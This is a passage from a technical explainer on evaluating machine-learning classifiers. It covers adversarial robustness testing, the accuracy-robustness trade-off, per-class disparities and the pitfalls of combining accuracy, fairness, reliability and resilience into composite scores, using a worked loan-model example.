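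| Added defence | Dataset | Robust accuracy without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, first model | CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, second model | CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, third model | CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case, the defended model did better under AutoAttack, but the adapted attack left it slightly worse off than it had been without the defence. The adapted attack on the Neural ODE block reused altered pictures made for the original model. A gain of one or two points under AutoAttack alone is therefore weak evidence that a new defence works.

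To limit the problem, Croce and colleagues generally accept only models with usable gradients, no randomness and no internal optimisation loop. This makes the scores more trustworthy, but the list is little help in judging defences such as diffusion purification.

### A resilience curve

All these scores apply to one budget. Suppose the lender repeats its attack at six budgets, given as a share of each field's range.

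| Budget | Model A, resilience | Model B, resilience | Model A, robust accuracy | Model B, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.940 | 0.860 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.846 | 0.826 |
| 2% | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.705 | 0.774 |
| 5% | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.329 | 0.516 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.215 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.000 | 0.017 |

Model B is more resilient at every budget above zero, but model A has the higher robust accuracy at 1%. A lender whose checks catch any misstatement above 1% would miss model A's advantage if the report gave only the 5% row.

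A reasonable single-number summary of the curve is the budget at which the attack overturns half of the model's correct decisions. Interpolating between the table's rows gives about 4% for model A and 6% for model B. Carlini and colleagues mention a similar measure, the average or median size of the smallest change that causes an error.

The curve can also reveal a faulty test. A larger budget allows everything that a smaller one does, so resilience should never rise with the budget. It should also eventually fall to zero, because an attacker with no limit can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. If model B had levelled off at 0.40 however large the budget, the most likely explanation would be a broken attack. A curve can also stay above zero when the attack works, either because the model approves everybody, which keeps resilience at 1 for any budget, or because the attacker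 may change only some of the fields. To rule out the second cause, the lender should run this check once with every field open to change.

Even a full curve covers only one kind of change. Talluri describes a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose whichever attack worked best, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Budgets for loan forms and text

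A pixel budget is based on the assumption that a small change to every pixel doesn't change what the picture shows, which doesn't carry over to the fields of a loan form. For yes/no columns, which Pejo's census records probably have in large numbers, a pixel budget has the same fault as the Gaussian noise in the last section. A budget of 0.3 allows values that no real record could contain, yet rules out the realistic change from clerk to driver, which changes two columns by 1 each. For yes/no columns, Carlini and colleagues suggest limiting the number of altered fields instead.

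They also argue that a model which fails against small numerical changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. That is plausible for pictures but doubtful for loan applications. Some of the 611 decisions that the attack overturned may have required changing an applicant's age or repayment history, which the applicant can't alter. Model A's resilience against real applicants could therefore be well above 0.35.

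A better test starts from the form and asks who supplies each field.

| Field | Source | Change allowed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Identity document | None |
| Past repayments | Credit bureau | None |
| Income | Payslips | None |
| Purpose of the loan | Applicant | Any of 8 options |
| Occupation | Applicant | Any of 12 options |
| Monthly spending | Applicant | Any of 5 bands |

These rules allow 8 × 12 × 5 = 480 versions of each application. The lender can run the model on every version for each of the 940 applicants whom model A classifies correctly. That is about 450,000 runs, which takes little computation for most loan models. Because this tests every version the threat model allows, the result is exact for those applicants, and the lender needs neither PGD nor a certificate.

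The allowed changes must also keep the true label the same. An applicant who falsely reports lower spending is no more likely to repay, so an approval on that basis is an error. But if an applicant really does spend less, they may have become a better risk, and the model may be right to change its decision.

Text poses the same difficulty as yes/no columns, but with many more possible versions. Pejo's attack altered the numerical summary of each film review, not its words, and there may be no review that produces the altered numbers. A more realistic test would replace words with synonyms and limit how many words may change. But a review with ten replaceable words and five synonyms for each has $6^{10}$ versions, or about 60 million. Trying them all for every review is rarely practical, so the tester has to search among them without trying every one, and the score is again only an upper bound.

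## When the four scores disagree on one model

Under an attack with a 5% budget, the lender's model A scores 0.94 for accuracy, 0.92 for fairness (demographic parity), 0.97 for reliability and 0.35 for resilience. Somebody who read only the reliability score would think the model very steady, and somebody who read only the resilience score would probably reject it. A disagreement like this can have three causes:

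- The scores count different events, so they can differ even if the model has no special weakness.
- The way of measuring creates a difference that isn't in the model, or hides one that is.
- Improving one property really does make another worse.

The lender should find out why the scores disagree before it decides which one matters most, because it has to give up some of one property to get more of another only when the two actually conflict.

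### How to tell the causes apart

Model A's reliability and resilience scores differ mostly because reliability counts changes under random noise and resilience counts successful attacks, so both scores can be right. To check whether a disagreement comes from how the scores are defined, the lender can calculate the scores of a perfect model and a useless one. A perfect loan classifier scores 1 on accuracy but only 0.886 on parity, and a model that refuses everybody scores 1 on everything except accuracy. If either shows the same pattern as the model under test, the definitions alone may explain the disagreement.

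The lender can check the measurement by repeating the test with a different budget, attack or denominator. Model A's resilience is 0.90 at a budget of 1% and 0 at 20%, so the choice of budget alone could determine whether it agrees with the other scores. The denominator also matters, because at a budget of 1% model A has higher robust accuracy than model B but lower resilience.

A weak attack can hide a difference too. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) compared 326 image classifiers on nine measures, testing resilience with PGD and a simpler one-step attack. Under these attacks, a long training recipe known as A1 appeared to raise resilience from 0.12 to 0.47 with no loss of accuracy. Under AutoAttack, resilience rose only from 0.03 to 0.05. A harsher budget is unlikely to explain the lower scores, because models with adversarial training did better under AutoAttack (0.68)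 than under the simpler attacks (0.52). The simpler attacks probably failed to find the errors, perhaps because of the hidden gradients described in the last section.

To identify a real trade-off between scores, the tester needs to compare two versions of the model that differ in one respect, such as the same network with and without adversarial training, because one model's scores can't show it. The tester should train each version several times, since a different random start also changes the scores. If resilience rises and accuracy falls by more than the scores vary between runs of the same version, the trade-off is real for that training method, though another method might avoid it.

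Hesse and colleagues made 11 comparisons of roughly this kind. On average, adversarial training raised resilience from 0.12 to 0.52 and lowered accuracy from 0.82 to 0.74. Yet across all 326 models, accuracy and resilience were positively correlated. The models also differ in size, design and training data, which can improve both scores, so the correlation alone would not have shown that adversarial training lowers accuracy. For example, ResNet50, a popular network from 2015, has an accuracy of 0.76 and a resilience of 0.03, while the model that came first in their overall ranking has 0.88 and 0.21.

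Model A scores 0.94 for accuracy and 0.35 for resilience, while model B scores 0.86 and 0.60. This also looks like a trade-off, but unless B is a retrained version of A, the lender can't tell whether making B more resilient lowered its accuracy or B is less accurate for unrelated reasons.

### One dependable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) makes the best-known argument that accuracy and resilience can conflict. It uses an invented task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. One dependable feature equals the true label 95% of the time, and many other features are each only weakly correlated with the true label.

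Suppose there are 900 weak features, independent within each class and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for positive cases and −0.1 for negative ones. A single feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. The average of all 900 has a standard deviation of 1/30, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is right 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. For a positive case, the attacker subtracts 0.2 from each weak feature, which moves their mean from 0.1 to −0.1. The average now has the wrong sign 99.9% of the time. The dependable feature moves only from 1 to 0.8, so its sign stays the same.

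| Classifier | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Dependable feature alone | 0.950 | 0.950 | 1.000 |

No cleverer combination of the features escapes the conflict. If the dependable feature is right with probability $p$ and a classifier has an error rate of $\delta$ on unaltered cases, Tsipras and colleagues proved that

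$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$, the fraction is 19, so a classifier with 99% accuracy can have a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% accuracy can have at most 76%.

The 19 comes from two kinds of case that look the same to a classifier. After the attack, the weak features of a positive case look exactly like those of a negative one, but the dependable feature still points to positive in 95% of cases. The same mixture occurs naturally in the 5% of unaltered negative cases whose dependable feature is wrong. A classifier has to give both the same answer. If it answers "positive", it gets 95% of the attacked positive cases right and 5% of the unaltered negative ones wrong. Each percentage point of ordinary error therefore allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy.

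A loan model could face a similar trade-off between accuracy and resilience to attack. A credit bureau's record might be enough to predict correctly whether most applicants will repay, while dozens of self-reported answers each add a little information. A model that used the answers as well as the record would be more accurate than one that used the record alone, until applicants learned which answers to change.

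More data can't remove this conflict, since the bound applies even to a classifier that knows the distribution exactly. In practice, though, the amount of data changes how adversarial training affects ordinary accuracy. When Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on only a few handwritten digits, adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy, because the altered pictures served as extra examples. With the full training set, it lowered ordinary accuracy.

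### Is the trade-off avoidable?

The bound depends on the dependable feature sometimes being wrong. As $p$ approaches 1, the fraction grows without limit and the conflict disappears. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) analyses data with this more favourable structure. A network trained on it in the ordinary way is accurate but still easy to attack, because the training, rather than the data, leads it to rely on features that an attacker can flip. Adversarial training provably leads it to rely on the dependable features and achieve good accuracy under attack.

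Real pictures may be closer to this favourable case. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured how far each picture in four standard datasets is from the nearest picture of another class, defining distance as the largest difference in any pixel value. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance between two training pictures of different classes was 0.212, nearly seven times the usual limit of 0.031 on an attacker's change to any pixel value. In two of the datasets, a few duplicated or very noisy pictures were closer to another class than the rest were.

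If the classes are at least $2r$ apart, giving each input the label of the class with the closest possible member is both accurate and resilient. An input that an attacker has moved by less than $r$ is still less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from every other class, so its label can't change. For CIFAR-10, $r$ would be 0.106, over three times the usual limit on how far an attacker can move an input.

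But applying the rule requires knowing every picture that could belong to each class, not just the 50,000 in the training set. Yang and colleagues proved that a good classifier exists, but not that anyone can find it. They found signs that the obstacle is learning from limited data. The most resilient training methods did much better on training pictures than on new ones. For two of these methods, adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed that gap and improved accuracy with and without an attack.

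The amount of data is also important, according to *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which argues that robust classifiers that work on new cases exist but are hard to learn. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that adding unlabelled pictures to adversarial training has improved the trade-off between accuracy and resilience.

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, compare the most accurate classifier with the one that makes the fewest errors under attack, allowing classifiers of any shape. For an attack budget of $\varepsilon$, the two decision boundaries are never further apart than a constant times $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, or a constant times $\varepsilon$ if the most accurate classifier's boundary is smooth. Moving the boundary a small distance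 to resist attack lowers accuracy only slightly, unless many cases lie near the boundary.

Morris and colleagues describe the earlier theorem by Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues assume that the data are spread smoothly over the input space, while the dependable feature in Tsipras and colleagues' example takes only two values.

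Their guarantee for finite training sets also needs an enormous amount of data. The number of examples has to grow roughly as $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $C$ is between 1.5 and 3. For a loan form with ten numerical fields and a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, taking $C = 2$ gives $10^{20}$ applicants. That figure leaves out an unknown constant, but no plausible constant would reduce it to a number of applicants a lender could have.

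For pictures at the usual budget, then, most of the lost accuracy probably comes from limited data and imperfect training. The loss can also now be small. In spring 2026, the leading CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench was only about one percentage point less accurate than an ordinary model on the same list, though the two differ in more than their resistance to attack. The lender has less reason to expect a small loss. Two applicants with identical records can have different outcomes, so its classes aren't separated at all, and some of the fields that applicants can falsify may contain information that no other field does.

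### Why attack-resistant training helps some classes less

An average resilience score can hide large differences between classes. Classes here are labels such as "cat" or "will repay", not protected groups, but a protected group can also suffer if most of its members belong to a class with low resilience.

One explanation is that the attack's budget can exceed the strength of the best feature for some classes. Suppose a feature of strength 0.05 separates cars from other classes. An attack with a budget of 0.03 reduces its strength to 0.02, so it still points to the right class. If the best feature for telling cats from dogs has a strength of only 0.02, the same attack reduces it to −0.01, so it points to the wrong class. Adversarial training then teaches the network not to rely on this feature, and cats may have no stronger one to replace it.

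*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) proves a related result for a simplified model of adversarial training. Where a feature is weaker than the attack budget, adding more hard examples to the training set raises ordinary accuracy on hard examples but lowers accuracy on them under attack. The advice to gather more data may therefore fail when the hard examples come mostly from a few classes, because collecting more pictures of those classes could make them easier to attack.

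Benz and colleagues (2021), cited by Shah and colleagues, found that accuracy under attack can vary by more than 30 percentage points between the classes of one model. Shah and colleagues developed GF-Score to measure such differences without running an attack. For each picture, it takes the probability that the model gives to the true label, subtracts the highest probability given to any other label, sets negative results to zero and multiplies by about 1.25. The result is a lower bound on how much an attacker must alter the picture to change the label the model gives it. The score for each class is the average of the bounds for its pictures.

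The test covered 22 models with adversarial training or similar defences, 17 on CIFAR-10 and 5 on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. "Cat" was the weakest class in 13 of the CIFAR-10 models and "dog" in the other four, while "automobile" was the strongest in ten. The models were trained in many different ways, so the low scores for cats probably have more to do with their resemblance to dogs than with any one training method. In two ImageNet models, at least one class scored 0.000.

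Models with a higher average score also tended to have a larger gap between their strongest and weakest classes. Shah and colleagues see this as a tension between robustness and fairness. When they subtracted half of each model's gap from its average score, Augustin2020 fell from second to fifth among the CIFAR-10 models, and Wu2020 rose from 16th to 14th.

These two models also show how much the tension depends on the measurement.

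| | Wu2020 | Augustin2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy on RobustBench | 73.7% | 72.9% |
| Average GF-Score bound | 0.105 | 0.488 |
| Weakest class | 0.047 | 0.218 |
| Strongest class | 0.158 | 0.652 |
| Gap between them | 0.111 | 0.435 |
| Relative inequality (Gini coefficient) | 0.194 | 0.142 |

The two models withstand real attacks about equally well, but Augustin2020's average bound is more than four times as high. The likely reason is that Augustin2020 gives more confident probabilities, which GF-Score uses to compute its bounds. Greater confidence would raise both the average and the gap even if no class became easier or harder to attack.

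The Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality, measures differences relative to the average and leads to the opposite conclusion. It averages 0.17 among the nine CIFAR-10 models with the highest robust accuracy, compared with 0.23 among the other eight. The weakest class also has a higher bound in the more robust models, averaging 0.20 compared with 0.07. The absolute gap between the weakest class and the others is larger in the more robust models, but that is a poor reason to choose a model in which every class is easier to attack.

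### Comparisons of hundreds of models

A large early study of how such scores relate came from Corso, Karamadian and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems*. They evaluated over 500 image models on three tasks: recognising animals in photographs from automatic cameras, identifying land use in satellite images, and finding tumours in tissue samples. They used "reliability" as an umbrella term for five measures, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

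- Accuracy on ordinary test data.
- Accuracy on shifted data, such as pictures from new cameras, divided by ordinary accuracy.
- Accuracy under the four AutoAttack attacks at a budget of 3/255, divided by ordinary accuracy. This is the same as resilience.
- Calibration, scored as one minus the calibration error divided by 0.5.
- Detection of inputs that don't belong to the task at all, scored by the area under the ROC curve.

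The overall score is the plain average of the component scores. A model might have an accuracy of 0.80 that falls to 0.60 on shifted data and 0.20 under attack, a calibration error of 0.10, and a detection score of 0.85. It would score 0.80 for accuracy, 0.75 for shifted data, 0.25 for attack, 0.80 for calibration and 0.85 for detection, for an average of 0.69.

Corso and colleagues concluded that the five measures were largely independent. For each pair of measures, they calculated $R^2$, the share of the variation in one that a straight-line fit on the other explains. Of the 30 values (ten pairs on three tasks), 24 were below 0.2. That is a fairly lenient threshold for independence, since an $R^2$ of 0.2 corresponds to a correlation of 0.45.

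A more important limit is that these values only compare models trained with the same technique. Before calculating them, Corso and colleagues sorted the models into seven groups by training technique and subtracted each group's average, which removes any effect that a technique has equally on all its models. If adversarial training always lowered accuracy by five points and raised resilience by 0.3, the subtraction would erase both effects. The low values therefore mean that one score poorly predicts another within a group, but they don't rule out a trade-off between techniques. The study found such a trade-off with adversarial training, the only technique that raised resilience substantially and consistently, which always lowered accuracy on the animal photographs.

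Other techniques improved several scores at once. Ensembles, which combine the outputs of several models, raised every measure except detection and added 0.12 to the overall score on average. Fine-tuning a model already trained on a large collection of other pictures added about 0.08, as did training on pictures with ordinary distortions. Each gain is the difference between the best model in a group and the best ordinary model, so a technique with more attempts had a better chance of a high score. This makes the size of the gains less certain than their direction.

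Hesse and colleagues confirmed part of this on newer models. Pre-training without labels, followed by fine-tuning, raised accuracy from 0.81 to 0.84 and improved most of their other measures. Resilience also seemed to rise, from 0.16 to 0.24, but under AutoAttack the score stayed at 0.07. A developer can therefore expect pre-training to help with accuracy and natural shifts, but still needs a separate defence against attackers.

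Corso and colleagues left fairness out, and Hesse and colleagues used the balance between classes in place of fairness between groups of people. That balance was higher in more accurate models but fell slightly, from 0.80 to 0.78, with adversarial training. It is not known whether the lender's parity score would change in the same way.

### Scores that fall during training

Pejo tracked all four scores while several parties trained a shared model over ten rounds. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose as expected, but reliability and resilience fell from about 0.9 after the first round to between 0.05 and 0.3. The other two causes could explain most of this fall, so it may not mean that the model became less reliable and resilient because it became more accurate.

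After one round of training, a network may still give most pictures the same few labels. Hardly anything would then change its answers, and the early score of 0.9 would reflect how little the model had learned. Counting how often each label appeared after the first round would show whether this happened.

The low final resilience scores are largely due to the attack budget. Pejo's budget of 0.3 is nearly ten times the usual 8/255 and larger than 0.212, the distance Yang and colleagues found between the two closest CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes. At that budget, an attacker could replace one of those pictures with the other, so no classifier could get both right. Almost any model would probably end with a resilience near zero under such an attack, whatever its accuracy.

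To find out whether there is also a real trade-off, Pejo would have to repeat the test at 8/255 and compare the model with one trained to resist attacks. The other datasets don't suggest a general rule. On the census records, all the scores were fairly stable after the first round. On the film reviews, reliability stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 and resilience between 0.05 and 0.4, with no clear trend in either.

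Pejo's main result is about the parties that trained the model. Pejo estimated each party's contribution to a score as the average change in that score after adding its update to the others', then compared the parties' accuracy ranking with their rankings on the other scores. A correlation near zero means that how much a party helps accuracy doesn't predict how much it helps, say, resilience. Accuracy and resilience could still be related across finished models.

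Of the 32 correlations with accuracy, 11 are larger than 0.1 in size, though Pejo describes these as "a few exceptions". All 11 are among the 16 from experiments with four parties. The largest, −0.386, is between contributions to accuracy and to resilience on CIFAR-10.

Chance could account for many of these correlations. With only four parties to rank, unrelated rankings often look related. If each correlation is an average over Pejo's five repetitions, about 70% would exceed 0.1 in size even if the true correlation were zero, and roughly that share did. The experiments with 20 parties are better evidence of independence, since none of their correlations exceeds 0.08, although each party's contribution was also very small. Contributions to reliability under noise and to resilience against attacks did tend to rise together, with correlations above 0.5 in the four-party experiments with unevenly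 divided data.

### Conflicts over what a model should ignore

Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, offer a general explanation of why real trade-offs arise. In their account, properties such as fairness, robustness and privacy each require a model's output to stay the same under certain changes, which they call an invariance. Fairness requires this when a person's protected attribute changes, robustness when the surroundings change, and privacy when one person's record is removed from the training data. Accuracy, by contrast, improves when a model uses every signal that helps prediction, so a conflict arises when another property requires the model to ignore one of those signals.

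The example with one dependable feature fits this description, because using the 900 weak features improves accuracy and ignoring them improves resilience. For the lender, occupation might help to predict repayment, differ between the two groups and be easy to falsify. Dropping it would then lower accuracy but could improve both fairness and resilience, so two properties don't always conflict just because improving either one lowers accuracy.

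Binkyte and colleagues propose using knowledge of cause and effect to reduce such conflicts. The developer draws a diagram of which facts influence which, then blocks only the routes that the model shouldn't use. They tested the idea by predicting which of 6,000 simulated hospital patients would return within 30 days. A patient's age group affected both laboratory results, which the model was allowed to use, and type of insurance, which it was not. The data also contained differences between hospitals, such as in their images, that had no effect on the patients.

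They compared five methods:

- An ordinary model that used age, laboratory results, insurance and the hospital's marks.
- The same model with random noise added to every input, to protect privacy.
- A model without age as an input, trained with a penalty for unequal predictions between age groups.
- A model trained on data from many simulated hospitals and on copies of patients with altered insurance.
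- A model that used only the laboratory results and the identity of the hospital, as the diagram recommends.

The penalty for unequal predictions considerably reduced accuracy because it suppressed both the unfair effect of age through insurance and the legitimate effect through laboratory results. The model based on the diagram ranked first on accuracy, fairness, privacy and explainability, while the model trained on many hospitals ranked first on robustness. In this experiment, robustness meant good predictions for an unseen hospital, not resistance to attack.

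The design of the simulation favours the winning model, as Binkyte and colleagues largely acknowledge. They gave it the correct diagram, which a real developer would have to guess or estimate. It was also the only model that received the hospital's identity directly. This probably helps explain why it ranked first for accuracy even though it could not use insurance, a real cause of readmission in the simulation. Its explainability score was perfect because that score is defined by how much a model relies on the approved inputs.

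The fairness result also depends on the choice of score. Binkyte and colleagues measured how much the prediction changes when only the type of insurance changes, and a model that never uses insurance will always score perfectly on this. But the laboratory results differ between the age groups, so that model would probably predict readmission more often for one group than the other. It could therefore do worse on demographic parity than the model with the penalty.

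A developer can still use the diagram to work out which inputs cause a conflict and whether one change would improve several properties. But the diagram can't remove a conflict over a signal that is both informative and easy to falsify. In the task with 900 weak features, a developer who knew every cause and effect would still have to choose between a model that is 99.9% accurate without attackers and one that is 95% accurate with them.

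## Combining the scores into one number

Suppose the lender has now tested all three of its models with the same noise and the same attack, at a budget of 5%.

| Model | Accuracy | Fairness (parity) | Reliability | Resilience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

Model A is the most accurate and reliable, B the most resilient and C the fairest. The lender can use only one of them, so it may want a composite score, a single number computed from all four scores. To get one, it has to make every score run in the same direction (for example, higher is better), put the scores on a common scale, give each a weight, and pick a formula that combines them. Any of the three models can come first, depending on the choices the lender makes in these steps.

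### Direction

Every score has to rise as the model gets better. Accuracy already does, and Pejo's formulas make the other three measures do the same by subtracting a gap or a failure rate from 1. Skipping this subtraction rewards the wrong model. If the lender averaged in the attack's success rate instead of resilience, model A would get 0.65 for being easy to attack, and its average would rise to 0.87 while B's fell to 0.74.

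Some measures have no upper limit, such as log loss, which keeps growing as a classifier becomes more confident of the wrong answer. Subtracting them from 1 could give a negative score, so testers often divide by a maximum first. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) does this for fairness. It measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to an input the model shouldn't use, divides by a maximum sensitivity, and subtracts the result from 1.

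The choice of maximum can change which model ranks first. The gaps in approval rates between the lender's two groups are 0.08 for model A, 0.20 for B and 0.04 for C. If the lender used the largest of these gaps as the maximum, the fairness scores would be 0.60, 0 and 0.80 instead of 0.92, 0.80 and 0.96. The plain average of the four scores would then be 0.715 for A, 0.590 for B and 0.740 for C, so C would come first.

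### Normalisation, and how a bad model can change the winner

All four of the lender's scores run from 0 to 1, but a difference of 0.1 doesn't mean the same thing on each. The resilience scores of models A and B are 0.06 apart at an attack budget of 1% and 0.25 apart at 5%, so whoever sets the budget also decides how much resilience can affect the total.

Normalisation is meant to put the scores on a common scale. The usual method, min-max normalisation, gives the best model on each measure 1 and the worst 0:

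$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest score}}{\text{highest score} - \text{lowest score}}$$

For example, A gets 1 for accuracy, C gets 0, and B gets (0.86 − 0.82) / (0.94 − 0.82) = 0.33. Averaging the four normalised scores puts A well ahead.

Suppose somebody adds a model, D, which scores 0.50 for accuracy, 0.40 for parity, 0.50 for reliability and 0.40 for resilience. It is worse than B and C on all four scores, so the lender would never choose it.

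| Models compared | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.40 | |
| A, B, C and D | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.05 |

Model A drops from first place to third although none of the original scores has changed, an effect called rank reversal. It happens because D widens the range of accuracy from 0.12 to 0.44, and the ranges of parity and reliability by similar factors. A's lead on accuracy now covers a much smaller part of the scale. The range of resilience stays at 0.25 because D's score lies between A's and B's, so A's weakness there lowers its combined score as much as before.

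Min-max normalisation changes the weights. With three models, the lender would get the same order by averaging the raw scores with weights of 32% for accuracy, 24% for parity, 29% for reliability and 15% for resilience. Adding D changes these weights to 22%, 18%, 21% and 39%. A supplier who wanted B to win could therefore enter a second, deliberately bad model.

Removing one classifier from a published ranking can probably change the order of the others. *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (Albzour and Lam, 2026) ranks nine classifiers of cervical cell images by the average of eight min-max normalised measures. One network, EfficientNet-B0, was far behind the rest on several measures. Recomputing the ranking from the published table without that network keeps the top four in order but appears to swap fifth and sixth place, although the table's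 rounding leaves some doubt about the swap.

Min-max normalisation also magnifies differences that are too small to matter. In the same table, the nine calibration errors all lie between 0.004 and 0.010, so a difference of 0.001 covers about a sixth of the scale. A difference of 1.2 percentage points in accuracy covers the same share, but few doctors would give up that much accuracy to reduce calibration error by 0.001.

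Fixed end points prevent the reversal. If the lender decides before testing which levels of performance score 0 and 1 on each scale, adding another model can't change the scores of A, B and C. The lender still has to choose those levels, which also affects the weights, but it can defend its choice without referring to which models were tested.

### Weights

Without any further normalisation, equal weights give an average of 0.795 for model A, 0.790 for B and 0.780 for C. A's lead over B depends on resilience counting for no more than a quarter or so. Averaged over the other three scores, A is 0.09 ahead of B, and on resilience it is 0.25 behind. If the other three share the remaining weight equally, the two models tie when resilience has a weight of

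$$\frac{0.09}{0.09 + 0.25} = 0.265$$

At 27%, B ranks first, with 0.785 to A's 0.783. Any argument for 25% would probably support 27% equally well.

Choosing equal weights is a judgement about how much of one score the lender would exchange for another. An equally weighted average treats one percentage point of accuracy as worth one percentage point of resilience. For model A, a point of accuracy means 10 more correct decisions per 1,000 applicants. A point of resilience means 9.4 more if all 1,000 applicants attack, but only about one more if one in ten does. In the second case, a lender that cared only about the number of correct decisions would give resilience roughly a tenth of the weight of accuracy. A lender might give resilience more weight if successful attacks tend to be expensive, for instance because they come from people who never intended to repay.

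For the same reason, asking managers to rate the importance of resilience as a percentage is of little use. Their answer has no definite meaning until they know the sizes of the changes in resilience and accuracy they are weighing against each other, and on what budget.

### Four means and a minimum

The lender still has to combine the weighted scores. With $s_i$ for the scores and $w_i$ for weights that add up to 1, the three common means are

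$$\text{arithmetic} = \sum_i w_i s_i \qquad \text{geometric} = \prod_i s_i^{w_i} \qquad \text{quadratic} = \sqrt{\sum_i w_i s_i^2}$$

*Confidence regions for SAFE AI compliance scores* (Sokolov, Giudici and Kolesnikov, 2026) uses all three formulas and a fourth called TOPSIS. TOPSIS measures a model's distance from an ideal point and from a worst point, then divides the distance from the worst by the sum of the two distances. A more cautious lender might take each model's lowest score. The results below use equal weights, with the ideal point at 1 on every score and the worst point at 0 on every score.

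| Formula | A | B | C | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 0.795 | 0.790 | 0.780 | A |
| Quadratic mean | 0.836 | 0.798 | 0.798 | A |
| Geometric mean | 0.736 | 0.781 | 0.758 | B |
| TOPSIS | 0.717 | 0.769 | 0.742 | B |
| Minimum | 0.35 | 0.60 | 0.50 | B |

The formulas differ in how far a high score on one measure makes up for a low score on another, which is called compensation. The arithmetic mean allows full compensation, since a point gained on any measure raises it by the same amount. Model A's 0.97 for reliability therefore offsets part of its 0.35 for resilience. Because squaring gives more influence to scores that are already high, the quadratic mean even rewards uneven scores, which is hard to justify for a loan model.

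In the geometric mean, a percentage rise in one score cancels out an equal percentage fall in another. At model A's scores, raising resilience by one point has the same effect as raising accuracy by about 0.94/0.35 = 2.7 points, so the lender can raise the composite most by improving the weakest score. If any score is zero, the composite is also zero. This would happen to model A at an attack budget of 20%, where its resilience is 0.

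If the composite is the minimum of the component scores, a high score on one component cannot offset a low score on another. This rule is easy to explain, but it ignores every score except the lowest. Model A's accuracy could fall from 0.94 to 0.40 without changing its composite. Sokolov and colleagues also point out that when two component scores are nearly tied for lowest, the standard methods of calculating a margin of error can fail. In their test, two such methods gave intervals whose widths differed by about a quarter.

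B's higher score in the table depends on the attack budget of 5% as much as on the formula. At a budget of 2%, where A's resilience is 0.75 and B's is 0.90, A scores higher than B on the geometric mean as well, by 0.891 to 0.864.

The geometric mean is a reasonable choice when every property is necessary to some degree, as these four are for a lender. The arithmetic mean makes more sense when the scores measure the same kind of benefit and a gain in one can offset a loss in another, as with correct decisions at two branches.

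### The model that approves everyone

A useful test of any composite score is to apply it to a model that nobody should use. A model that approves all 1,000 applicants has an accuracy of 0.58. Like the model that refuses everybody, it scores 1 on the other three measures because its output never changes.

Its arithmetic mean is 0.895 and its geometric mean is 0.873, both higher than those of the three real models, A, B and C. It also scores higher than they do on the quadratic mean and on TOPSIS. Even a model that refuses everybody, with an accuracy of 0.42, would score higher than the real models on the arithmetic and geometric means.

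Ranking the models by their lowest score narrowly keeps the approve-everyone model out of first place. Its lowest score is 0.58, compared with B's 0.60, and it still ranks above C and A. An accuracy floor is safer. If the lender rejects any model with an accuracy below, say, 0.80 before computing a composite, the approve-everyone model and D both drop out. The floor has to be above 0.58, the accuracy a model gets by approving everyone.

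The problem comes from averaging accuracy with scores that Pejo deliberately kept separate from it. With equal weights, three quarters of the composite comes from scores that a model can maximize by always giving the same answer. On the arithmetic mean, model A beats the approve-everyone model only if the lender gives accuracy more than 41% of the weight.

Switching to another fairness definition may not help. A model that approves everyone has true and false positive rates of 1 in both groups, so it also gets a perfect score for equalized odds, even though that measure uses the true labels.

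Two other changes work better. The lender could replace reliability with the share of decisions that are right under noise, and resilience with robust accuracy. Model A would then average 0.776 and the approve-everyone model 0.685. However, the composite would then count accuracy three times.

Alternatively, the lender could set the zero of the accuracy scale at 0.58 instead of 0. Model A's accuracy of 0.94 would become (0.94 − 0.58) / 0.42 = 0.86, and the approve-everyone model's would become 0. The approve-everyone model's geometric mean would also be 0, appropriately, but its arithmetic mean would still be 0.75, second only to A's 0.774. The rescaling therefore has to be combined with a formula that limits how much high scores can offset a low one.

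### A trust score with no accuracy in it

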